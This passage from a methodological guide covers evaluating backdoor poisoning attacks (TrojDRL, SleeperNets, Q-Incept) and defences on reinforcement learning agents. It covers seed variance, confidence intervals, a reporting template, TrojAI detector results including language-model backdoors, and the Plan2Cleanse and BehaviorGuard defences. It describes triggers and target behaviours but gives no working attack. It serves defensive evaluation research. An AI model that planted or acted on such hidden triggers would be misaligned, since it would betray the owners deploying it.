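The learning algorithm also affects attack success. In Q\*bert, Q-Incept reached 100% attack success against PPO at β = 0.1% but only 92.6% against DQN at β = 0.5%. An evaluator should therefore report that an agent trained in a particular way was hard to poison, rather than rank games by how hard they are to poison.

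The two Breakout experiments show that one game can supply several conditions. The SleeperNets paper used "move right" as the target action, and the Q-Incept paper used "do nothing". Both found Breakout easy to poison, so the choice of "do nothing" is probably not the only reason. However, the SleeperNets experiment did not limit the rewards, so it can't show whether "move right" would be equally easy under the Q-Incept paper's limits.

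### Varying difficulty within one game

A better test would change one property at a time in a single game. Breakout is a good choice because the attacks succeed there, which leaves room to see them fail. The following design varies action cost:

1. **Add a penalty to the target action.** Use "do nothing" as the target. When the agent chooses it, a small program locks the paddle for the next k decisions. Set k to 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in separate versions of the game. At the highest setting, the lock lasts about a second.
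2. **Check that the game is otherwise the same.** The agent can still keep the paddle still by pressing FIRE, which has no effect while the ball is in play. Train unpoisoned agents on all five versions and confirm that their scores are similar.
3. **Measure the action cost.** Save many positions from these agents' games. From each position, play on once with the agent's own choice and once with the target action, and average the difference in discounted return. Use the same reward clipping as in training.
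4. **Run the attacks.** Poison new agents with TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, with the same trigger, number of training steps, β and reward limits in every version. Keep the trigger off the screen while the ball is out of play or the paddle is locked.
5. **Plot the results against the measured cost.** Show both ASR and benign return, and include the rate at which unpoisoned agents take the target action when they see the trigger.

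This takes 20 training runs per seed, because each of the five versions needs one run for each of the three attacks and one run without poisoning. If action cost is what protects an agent, TrojDRL and SleeperNets should begin to fail as the cost approaches the width of the reward range, while Q-Incept should keep working at higher costs.

Agents will choose "do nothing" less often as k increases, so the attacks might fail because the agent rarely tries the target action, rather than because the action lowers its return. The evaluator should count the poisoned steps that contain the target action and add a version of TrojDRL that forces the target action equally often at every k. If that version also fails at high k, rarity can't be the whole explanation.

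The other properties need their own changes, made one at a time from the ordinary version of the game.

| Property | Change to Breakout | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to play well | Raise the probability of sticky actions from 0 to 25% | Whether unpoisoned agents still play competently |
| Many actions | Offer all 18 joystick inputs instead of four | Inputs with the same effect, which need merging before counting successes |
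| Sparse rewards | Pay the agent for every tenth brick only | Whether the largest single reward changes |
| Bounded rewards | Widen the range the attacker may use, for example from 0 to 1 up to −5 to 5 | Damage to normal play |
| Early termination | End the episode after the first lost life | The action cost, which may also change |
| Spare capacity | Halve the width of the network's layers several times | The drop in score without poisoning |

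An evaluator can reuse the unpoisoned agents from the first experiment, use an observation attack to make them choose "do nothing" at the same share of steps in all five versions, and record how much return they lose. If the explanation of the StarCraft results is right, they should lose more return as k increases, even as the reward-based backdoors become harder to plant.

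## Training the victims, repeating the runs and reporting uncertainty

An attack result depends partly on which agents the evaluator trained, because chance affects training. Two agents trained with identical settings can differ widely in skill and in how readily they learn a backdoor. The backdoor papers discussed so far mostly trained three or five agents per condition, and an average over so few can mislead.

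### Checking that the victim can play

A victim that plays badly can distort ASR. An agent stuck on one action will have an ASR of 100% if that is the target action, even without a backdoor. A weak agent also has less return to lose by obeying the trigger. If a game never gives negative rewards, no action can lose an agent more than the return it expects to earn, so an attacker with limited rewards may succeed against a beginner and fail against an expert.

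Return loss also becomes unreliable for a weak agent. A Pong agent that scores −15 is only 5.7 points better than random play at −20.7. If its score under attack varies by 2 points by chance, its damage share changes by 35 percentage points. For an agent that scores 20, the same variation changes the damage share by 5 percentage points.

This is another reason to compare unpoisoned agents with published scores before attacking, while allowing for chance differences. The table gives scores for unpoisoned PPO agents from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, over five seeds. The last column shows how far the average of five new agents could differ from the published average by chance, if the new agents vary as much as the published ones did. It equals 2.306 × standard deviation × √(2/5), where 2.306 comes from the t-distribution for a 95% interval.

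| Game | Published average | Standard deviation | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 476.5 | 9.4 | 14 (3%) |
| Q\*bert | 17,322 | 1,773 | 2,586 (15%) |
| Frogger | 380.4 | 89.1 | 130 (34%) |
| Pacman | 628.7 | 236.5 | 345 (55%) |

In Breakout, this check would catch even a small fault in the training setup. In Pacman, five agents that averaged only 300 points would pass, so the evaluator needs more seeds there.

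Matching the published victims' performance shows only that the new victims are equally good, and the published ones may be poor, as the PPO agents were in the Daze test on Half Cheetah.

An evaluator may replace a weak training setup before running any attack. Once the attacks begin, the evaluator has to keep poisoned agents that play badly in the results, because the poisoning may have caused the bad play.

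### How the training recipe changes a backdoor

Two victims with the same score can differ in how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. Ma, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Angel or Demon* with seven common training modifications that developers use to preserve a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning.

The nine tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum (classic control), Lunar Lander and BipedalWalker (physics control), and Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah (robotics). The attacks were TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, with β capped at 0.4%. The attacker acted either during the original training or after it. The main experiment had 47 backdoors × 4 attacks × 8 recipes × 2 moments of attack × 3 seeds = 9,024 cases. Another 5,640 cases tested combinations of modifications, for a total of 14,664, but each condition had only three seeds.

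The modifications had modest effects when the attacker added the backdoor during the original training. The table shows average ASR over the four attacks when the attacker added it afterwards. The last column shows normal performance on the robotic tasks, scaled from 0 for random play to 1 for the target score.

| Modification | What it does | Classic | Physics | Robotic | Normal performance, robotic |
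|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | Keeps every weight within a fixed range | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | 0.720 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 0.611 |
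| Layer normalisation | Rescales the activity in each layer | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
| ReDo | Resets inactive neurons | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.605 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | Looks for weights where small changes do little harm | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

For weight decay, the physics and robotic entries are the means of the four attacks' results and differ from the averages printed in the paper (0.251 and 0.163).

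Ma and colleagues conclude that only SAM strengthens backdoors and that the other six weaken them. This is accurate for the robotic tasks, where SAM raised ASR from 0.178 to 0.326 and also improved normal performance. It holds less well elsewhere, since SAM lowered ASR in classic control and weight clipping raised it in physics control. About three quarters of SAM's effect on the robotic tasks comes from TrojDRL, whose ASR rose from 0.344 to 0.778, while SleeperNets' ASR fell slightly.

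An owner could not have predicted these differences from ordinary scores. Without poisoning, no single modification changed average performance by more than 0.012.

The researchers propose three mechanisms:

- **Disrupted pathways.** A backdoor seems to rely on a few unusually large weights. Clipping, perturbing or resetting weights breaks these connections, and the backdoor then has to compete with the normal task to rebuild them. Weights are larger in a fully trained agent, so clipping changes more of them.
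- **Less distinctive triggers.** Normalisation and weight decay make the network treat triggered and ordinary observations more alike. The backdoor then shares connections with normal play, and continued training keeps disturbing it.
- **Amplified backdoor gradients.** Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and uses the gradient it finds there. Rare triggered steps create steep slopes in the loss, so they gain influence. SAM then settles in a region where later changes to the weights do little to remove the backdoor.

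Measurements of the networks' weights and gradients fit these explanations but don't prove them. A proof for SAM assumes that all triggered steps push the weights in the same direction, and that the curvature of the loss in that direction doesn't depend on the ordinary task.

The effects also depend on the learning algorithm. For agents trained with MADDPG in a multi-agent predator-prey game, layer normalisation cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 65.4% to 0.7% when the attack took place during training. An evaluator should use the training recipe that the owner will use, keep it the same for every attack, and report it in full.

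### Where the variation comes from

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". It lists causes of variation between runs, including the network's starting weights, exploration, the order of the training data and small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic. For attack evaluations, it helps to separate four sources of variation.

| Source | What changes | How to repeat it | How to combine the results |
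|---|---|---|---|
| Victim seed | Starting weights, exploration, order of data | Train another agent | Show every agent, then summarise |
| Attacker seed | Choice of poisoned steps, starting point of a search, the attacker's own network | Run the attack again | For a worst-case test, keep the lowest return for each victim |
| Episode | Starting position, sticky actions, random moves | Play again with the same agent | Average within each agent |
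| Game | Rules, rewards, observations | Add a game | Show each game separately |

In an observation attack, the evaluator can hold the victim fixed and vary only the attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests the effects of training seeds and attack restarts separately. Three training seeds gave almost the same average success under attack, from 94.6% to 95.1%, but success in the worst test condition ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%. The researchers also restarted PGD from five random points and kept the lowest success rate. The lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low, so the evaluator should rerun the strongest attack on new episodes.

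In a poisoning experiment, the result of each run depends on randomness in both the victim's training and the attack. Fixing the victim's seed doesn't fully separate the two, because the first poisoned step changes the training that follows. Even without poisoning, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that two sets of 100 runs with the same seeds were only weakly correlated. Publishing the seeds therefore doesn't replace publishing the results of every run.

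Many papers play 100 episodes with each agent. This measures each agent precisely, but it says nothing about what another training run would produce. If agents differ with standard deviation σ_a, episodes within one agent differ with standard deviation σ_e, and the evaluator plays m episodes with each of n agents, then

standard error of the mean = √(σ_a²/n + σ_e²/(n·m))

Suppose σ_a is 20 points and σ_e is 30. Evaluating one agent for 100 episodes gives a standard error of 20.2 points, and 10,000 episodes reduce it only to 20.0. Evaluating five agents for 20 episodes each, also 100 in total, reduces it to 9.4. Training the four additional agents takes more compute, which is why evaluators are tempted to add episodes instead.

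*CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how much extra seeds help. Its researchers trained every baseline method with 20 seeds in eight environments and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean. The half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. In the hardest environments, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because agents occasionally failed to learn.

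Relying on a single seed is especially risky when plotting attack success against the poisoning rate. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models, the attack success rate jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The researchers noted that with one seed they could not tell a real threshold from a gradual rise with large differences between seeds, so they repeated the experiment with more seeds.

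### What five Pacman agents can show

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues give an average ASR of 60.1% in Pacman at β = 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 46.1% over five seeds. The usual 95% interval for the mean is

60.1 ± 2.776 × 46.1/√5 = 60.1 ± 57.2

This runs from about 3% to 117%. No ASR can exceed 100%, so the calculation's assumption of roughly bell-shaped results is clearly wrong here.

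The paper doesn't list the five results, but each must lie between 0% and 100%. They must add up to 300.5, and their squared distances from the mean must add up to 4 × 46.1², or about 8,501. If one agent had scored the mean, 60.1%, the most widely spread results possible for the other four would be 100, 100, 40.4 and 0. Their squared distances add up to only about 7,200, so no agent can have scored 60.1%.

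The same reasoning rules out every score between 23% and 77%. For the mean to be 60.1%, three agents must have scored above that range and two below it. For example, three could have scored 93.8% and two 9.6%. The attack mostly worked on three agents and mostly failed on two, so no agent scored close to the mean.

This assumes that the standard deviation measures differences between seeds, as another result in the same table suggests. TrojDRL's ASR in Frogger at β = 0.3% is 4.42% with a standard deviation of 9.88%. This is the largest standard deviation that five results with that mean can have, and it occurs only when four seeds are at 0% and one is at about 22%. A standard deviation over all 500 episodes would be unlikely to match that maximum so closely.

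A more useful figure for Pacman is the chance that a new training run produces a working backdoor. Three successes in five runs give an estimate of 60%. The Wilson interval, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

with p = 0.6, n = 5 and z = 1.96. It runs from 23% to 88%. With 12 successes in 20 runs, it would run from 39% to 78%.

Five successes in five runs still leave a wide interval for the success rate, from 57% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same interval method with 50 seeds, where 50 successes give 92.9% to 100%.

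The Pacman results are also too noisy to rank the attacks at this β. TrojDRL averaged 48.9% with a standard deviation of 30.3%, so Q-Incept's lead is 11 points with a standard error of about 25.

In a later comparison, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* may have combined results from two Q-Incept experiments on Pacman. It lists Q-Incept at β = 0.3% with an ASR of 100% and a benign return of 457.1 ± 87.3. The Q-Incept paper reports that return and standard deviation for β = 0.1%, where ASR was 60.1%. At β = 0.3%, the return was 583.0, close to Daze's 591.8. If the figures came from different experiments, Daze's apparent advantage over Q-Incept in benign return nearly disappears. Evaluators should always report ASR and benign return for the same agents.

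### Combining several games

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a better way to summarize results on benchmarks with many games and few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of these runs to simulate what a typical paper might report. Median scores varied so much between samples that the ranking of algorithms could reverse. Researchers would need about 50 to 100 runs per game to compare medians reliably.

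*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the *interquartile mean*. The evaluator puts the scores from all games on one scale, pools them across runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme score has little effect on this mean, and it varies less between samples than the median does.

For one game with n seeds, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discards the n/4 lowest and n/4 highest results, rounding n/4 down. With nine seeds, this leaves the middle five.

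The interval comes from a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are seeds, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of all the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means every game keeps its own number of runs. The interval shows how much the summary might change with new training runs on these games. It doesn't cover other games, because the procedure never replaces one game with another.

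Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three, and warned that the bootstrap is less useful for a single game with few runs. With three seeds, a bootstrap resample has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the worst seed three times. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from the worst seed to the best. If the seeds are independent, this range contains the true median only 75% of the time.

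*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, draws seeds first and then test items within each seed. This keeps results from one agent together, but according to the paper, coverage is only approximate with three seeds.

Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals can also mislead when an attack either works fully or fails in each run. If a backdoor works in two of ten runs on a game, the interquartile mean discards both successes and gives an ASR of 0%, although an owner faces a one-in-five chance of deploying a compromised agent. If it works in all five runs, every bootstrap sample is identical and the bootstrap interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 57%.

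For these outcomes, the *performance profile* of Agarwal and colleagues is more informative. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

For Pacman, the profile would stay flat at 60% from τ = 23% to τ = 77%, which makes the split between the agents obvious. An evaluator should draw one profile per game, because a profile pooled across games can't show whether failures came from unlucky seeds or from one resistant game.

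### Tuning and selection

Attackers usually tune their own method, so a fair comparison gives rival attacks the same number of trial settings and the same computing time. In the Q-Incept experiments, the rival attacks used the same settings in every environment, but two of Q-Incept's settings varied. Its value network updated at intervals ranging from every 2 steps in Highway Merge to every 50 in the Atari games, and the wait before poisoning began also differed. Rathbun and colleagues chose both settings to balance attack performance against the computation required. These settings don't apply to the rivals, which have no value network, but only Q-Incept was adjusted for each environment.

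Small training choices can reverse the ranking of methods. In one task in *CRAX*, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had beaten them.

Reporting only the best setting also exaggerates an attack's success. If ten settings are equally good and each measured ASR has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose a setting with one group of seeds and measure its ASR with new seeds.

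Choosing the best moment in training has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm's final scores with scores under rules that take a maximum, and found that the choice of rule mattered more than the real difference between algorithms. An evaluator should decide in advance when training ends and how many seeds to run, because adding seeds until the average looks good is also a form of selection.

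Comparing many attacks on many games increases the chance of a false finding. With 14 independent comparisons between equally good attacks, each at the 95% level, there is a 51% chance that at least one will appear to show a real difference. Dividing the 5% error rate by 14 corrects for this but makes each confidence interval wider.

**Averages that hide a failure.** TrojDRL's results in *Angel or Demon* show how an average across games can mislead. These are the figures for backdoors added after training, without any modification:

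| Task | ASR | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.785 | 0.023 |
| Reacher | 0.034 | 1.000 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.000 | 0.340 |
| Average of the three | 0.273 | 0.454 |

The attack ruined the Hopper agent, had almost no effect on Reacher, and damaged Half Cheetah without planting a backdoor, so it did not succeed on any of the three. Averaged together, these results look like a weak backdoor in an agent of middling skill. The failures are even harder to see in the paper's own average for TrojDRL on robotic tasks, which is 0.344 with normal performance of 0.722.

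*TooBadRL* also reports a high ASR alongside poor play: a rival attack reached 78.3% in BipedalWalker while normal performance fell to 45.3%. To avoid crediting such results, an evaluator can set two thresholds in advance, for example an ASR of at least 90% and a benign return of at least 90% of the unpoisoned average, and count a run as a success only if the same agent meets both. The evaluator can then compare attacks by the number of successful runs in each game, with its Wilson interval.

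### A reporting template

The following template is for reporting the results of a poisoning attack and belongs next to the threat model. The right-hand column contains example entries for Q-Incept on Pacman at β = 0.1%. The unpoisoned score comes from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, and the other figures come from the Q-Incept paper.

| Item | What to report | Q-Incept on Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Exact version and settings | PacmanNoFrameskip-v4 |
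| Victim | Algorithm, software, training steps, every modification to training | PPO from the CleanRL library, 40 million steps, learning rate 0.00025 |
| Victim's skill | Unpoisoned score for each seed, and a published score for comparison | 628.7 ± 236.5 over five seeds; no individual scores |
| Poisoning | β and the number of altered steps | 0.1%, at most 40,000 steps |
| Repetition | Number of victims, attackers per victim and episodes per agent | Five poisoned training runs, 100 episodes each |
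| ASR | Result for each seed, then a summary | 60.1% ± 46.1%; three seeds above 77% and two below 23% |
| Base rate | How often unpoisoned agents take the target action when they see the trigger | Not reported |
| Benign return | Result for each seed, from the same agents as the ASR | 457.1 ± 87.3; no individual results |
| Damage | Return with and without the trigger, for poisoned and unpoisoned agents | Not reported |
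| Successful runs | Number of runs that meet both thresholds, with a Wilson interval | Unknown without paired results |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each attack, and the seeds used to choose them | Final settings given, but not the number tried |
| Exclusions | Every run, game or setting left out, with the reason | None mentioned |

For an observation attack, the evaluator should replace the poisoning line with ε, its norm and the share of attacked steps. The evaluator should also replace the ASR line with each victim's lowest return under any attack. A small file with one row per run, giving the seed, the ASR and both returns, would let readers recalculate every summary.

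## What a small set of games can show about safety

One game is enough to show that an attack can work. Claims about which attack is stronger, or how many agents are vulnerable, need results from more games. Even many failed attacks can't prove that an agent is safe. The table gives a published example of each kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Published example | What the example supports |
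|---|---|---|---|
| This attack can work | One game, with an unpoisoned agent for comparison | TrojDRL in Breakout | An attacker with the stated access can plant a backdoor |
| Attack A beats attack B | Varied tasks, with equal powers and budgets | SleeperNets against TrojDRL and BadRL | SleeperNets did best on six tasks with no limit on rewards |
| Most agents are vulnerable | A random sample of tasks | The statement by Gleave and colleagues that trained policies are vulnerable to altered images | Agents in a few Atari games were vulnerable |
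| This defence makes agents safe | A defined range of use, attackers who know the defence, and proofs where possible | The conclusion of *Plan2Cleanse* that its method can neutralise even very stealthy backdoors in practice | The method countered certain backdoors in five environments |

Gleave and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song as evidence that agents are vulnerable to altered images. Those two papers tested four Atari games between them and showed that some agents have this weakness, and later work has found it in many more games. But researchers didn't choose the games at random, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of agents has the weakness or to claim that most do.

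### If every attack fails

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool, attacks an agent trained on each one, and never succeeds. If a share p of the tasks in the pool is vulnerable, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random tasks, no successful attack | Upper bound on the vulnerable share |
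|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 57 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an attack fails on all five games tested, almost half of all tasks could still be vulnerable to it. To lower the upper bound on that share to about 5%, an evaluator would need to see the attack fail on 57 tasks, as many as in the full Atari set behind Atari-5.

The same reasoning works for successes. If an attack succeeds on all n random tasks, the lower bound on the vulnerable share is 0.05^(1/n), which is 47% for four tasks and 55% for five. To claim that most tasks in the pool are vulnerable, an evaluator therefore needs at least five successes out of five, or seven out of eight if the attack fails once.

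Real evaluations rarely justify even these bounds, because researchers choose games by hand, for the reasons described earlier. These games may not be as vulnerable as the rest, and the formula does not correct for this.

Related games also provide less information than the same number of independent games. If n games come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, they count as roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent games. With families of seven and a correlation of 0.5, 57 games count as about 14, and the bound rises from 5% to 19%.

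The bound also covers only the attacks that the evaluator tried. If these succeed on a vulnerable task with probability d, then

upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

Evaluators can estimate d by planting backdoors themselves and counting how often a search finds them. In a simulated wireless network with backdoors that seldom activated, *Plan2Cleanse* found a working trigger in 73.5% of searches, and an older method, PolicyCleanse, found one in 12.1%. If these rates held on every task, 57 failed searches would give a bound of 7% with Plan2Cleanse and 42% with PolicyCleanse. For a kind of trigger that neither method can find, d is zero and the failures give no bound.

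### TrojAI: many agents, few tasks

The largest public test of backdoor detectors for trained agents comes from TrojAI, the US government programme. Research teams submitted programs that estimate the probability that a trained agent has a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran these programs on agents that the teams had never seen.

The main measure was the AUC, the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

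*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a simple detector called linear weight analysis. It compares the weights of agents known to be clean or poisoned, keeps the 25 groups of weights that best separate them, selects individual weights within those groups, and fits a logistic regression. Seven versions were almost perfect in the first reinforcement learning round, but all seven did worse in the second.

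| | LavaWorld, July 2023 | Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One line of lava with a single gap | Lava squares in random places, with at least one safe path |
| Trigger | All numbers in the observation multiplied by one constant and shifted by another | Five lava squares in a cross |
| Can the trigger occur naturally? | No | Yes |
| Behaviour the attacker rewards | Entering any lava while the trigger is present | Entering the lava of the cross, even after it has left the agent's view |
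| Agents for training detectors | 238 | 222 |
| Average storage per agent | 0.3 MB | 69 MB |
| AUC of linear weight analysis | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Best AUC of any other method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The layout, the trigger, the attacker's reward and the size of the networks all changed together, so the results don't show what caused the drop. Network size is a plausible cause, because the later agents took up about 200 times as much storage, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors based on weights generally work much better on small networks than on large, complex ones.

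A shortage of training examples is a less likely explanation, because the results in the table come from detectors trained on 222 agents, nearly as many as in the first round. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, announced that the second round would begin with a single example agent and that more would follow.

Another method reached 1.00 in the second round, so the poisoned agents still contained detectable traces. The drop is therefore a weakness of linear weight analysis, and a team that tested only on LavaWorld would have missed it. In a round on finding objects in images, linear weight analysis had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56, while another method reached 0.93.

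Two more reinforcement learning rounds followed in 2024. One used Colorful Memory, a grid task in which the agent has to remember an object it saw earlier, and the trigger is a pattern of wall colours. The other used a modified Safety Gymnasium task, in which a wheeled robot drives to a target and other moving objects activate the backdoor by flanking or following the robot. The average AUC was about 0.95 in both rounds, but these averages include only detectors that had passed a quality threshold.

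Average accuracy can also hide an error that many detectors share. In Colorful Memory, 17 detectors judged 48 agents each and were right 87% of the time on average, but 12 of the 17 misjudged the same agent.

The four rounds contain 1,912 agents but only four tasks, three of which are grid worlds built with MiniGrid. Even if the tasks had been a random sample and a detector had worked on all four, the upper bound on the share of tasks where it fails would be 53%, and training more agents on the same tasks would not lower it.

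The programme also tested backdoor detection in language models, but no detector submitted for its October 2024 round on instruction-following models reached an AUC of 0.6. The organisers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how well detection works on language models trained by reinforcement learning.

About half of the programme's models had backdoors, which makes an alarm far more likely to be correct than it would be in ordinary use. If a detector catches every backdoor and raises false alarms on 5% of clean agents, 95% of its alarms are correct when half of the agents are poisoned. If only 1% of 10,000 agents are poisoned, it raises 100 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 17% are correct.

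### The environments behind two defences

Two defences published in 2026 go further and try to stop a backdoor while the agent is running. Their evaluations use overlapping sets of games.

| | Plan2Cleanse | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Breakout, Pong | Breakout, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders |
| Games between simulated robots | Run to Goal (Ants and Humans) | Run to Goal (Ants), Sumo (Humans), You Shall Not Pass |
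| Other tasks | A simulated wireless network | Cooperative tasks, labelled only by learning algorithm |
| What the defender needs | A simulator, and the ability to query the agent | Records of clean play, and the agent's action probabilities |

Plan2Cleanse is a defence that searches for triggers before the agent goes into use. In a two-player game, it tries out sequences of opponent moves and concentrates on those that make the agent do badly. When a real opponent later makes a similar move, the defence simulates several alternatives and replaces the agent's action with the best one.

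The table shows how often each search method found at least one working trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* used 500 seeds per method, with up to 1,000 episodes each.

| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless network, backdoor activates easily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
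| Wireless network, backdoor activates sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, backdoor activates rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse did no better than random search with four-legged "ant" robots, but it found 20 times as many triggers as random search with humanoid robots in the same game. A test with the ants alone would have made it look useless. Plan2Cleanse did well in all five settings, which is good evidence that it can find this kind of backdoor.

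Stopping the backdoors was harder. Under attack, the humanoid agent won 34.7% of its games without a defence, 39.7% with PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. In the ant version, PolicyCleanse did better, with 40.3% against 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse. Testing only one of these robots would have hidden that the better defence depends on the robot.

The search found no triggers in clean agents, which suggests it raises few false alarms. But clean agents can also have exploitable weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues found opponents that defeat normally trained agents in You Shall Not Pass, which differs from Run to Goal only in how a player wins. They trained each opponent for 20 million steps, so a search of 1,000 episodes may have been too short to find such weaknesses. *Plan2Cleanse* also acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers.

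**BehaviorGuard.** This defence looks for unusual action probabilities. For each action k, the defender measures the average probability μₖ and its standard deviation σₖ in clean play. The drift score at one step is

drift = ½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Suppose a Breakout agent gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The drift score then averages 2 in clean play. If a trigger raises the probability of "do nothing" to 0.95 and leaves the other three actions equally likely, the score rises to about 33. After five high scores in a row, the defence starts replacing the agent's action with a "reference action" half the time.

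*BehaviorGuard* reports nearly complete recovery. With the trigger present, the defence raised the average score from 33 to 518 in Breakout, where the clean score was 445, and from 141 to 1,656 in Seaquest, where the clean score was 1,663.

The Breakout result is odd, because the defended agent did better under attack than the original agent did in clean play. *BehaviorGuard* attributes such gains to "regularization effects" but doesn't test this. The defence must be changing the agent's play in some way besides removing the backdoor.

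The reference action is another reason for caution. It is the most common action at the same time step in clean play, regardless of what is on the screen. This can be a good guess in a game that unfolds the same way every time, but it probably works less well with sticky actions or varied starting positions. An evaluator should test the defence under those conditions before relying on the Atari results.

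The two papers also differ on older defences. Provable Defense removes unusual patterns from each observation. In Breakout with the trigger present, it preserved 94% of the clean score in the *Plan2Cleanse* tests but only 50% in the *BehaviorGuard* tests. A defence called SHINE did best in Breakout in the *BehaviorGuard* comparison. *Plan2Cleanse* omits it because SHINE's published results could not be reproduced, even with the official code and help from SHINE's first author.

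Differences in the task may explain part of the disagreement. *Plan2Cleanse* limits Breakout episodes to 550 steps. A clean agent scores 23 there, compared with 445 in *BehaviorGuard*. The undefended agent in *Plan2Cleanse* still scored 16 under attack, so the defences had little damage to repair. *Plan2Cleanse* also ends a Pong episode after the first point. The two papers' scores are not comparable, even though both use the names of standard games.

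### Robots and Go

The TurtleBot3 experiments described earlier are the most direct test of whether results from games carry over to hardware. The table repeats the attack success rates on the real robot and adds results for SleeperNets and for a second learning algorithm, TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* introduces the DGBA method.

| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
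|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets reached 100% in all six simulated tasks in its own paper, ahead of TrojDRL and BadRL, but came last on the robot. This is a clear reason not to use a ranking from games to predict one on hardware. However, the robot paper's threat model forbids the reward changes that SleeperNets depends on, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted the attack.

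The results show that a printed patch on the floor can activate a backdoor in a real robot, as Daze's foam trigger did. They are weaker evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere, because the study used one robot and one navigation task in an indoor space and doesn't report the number of trials. It also gives no base rate for the four target behaviours, one of which was driving straight ahead, which a clean robot often does anyway.

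The task also may not measure quite what its name suggests. The researchers counted a clean run as successful if the robot reached its goal without a collision, but they trained the robot with a reward for driving fast, turning little and keeping away from obstacles, with no term for reaching the goal.

Attacks through an opponent's behaviour don't need a printed patch. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the success of the adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so the victims could cope with strange behaviour that wasn't optimised against them.

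The researchers tried two defences. Hiding the opponent's position from the runner made it almost immune to the adversary, but also raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Training the victim further against the adversary protected it from that adversary only. Repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won by physically getting in the way.

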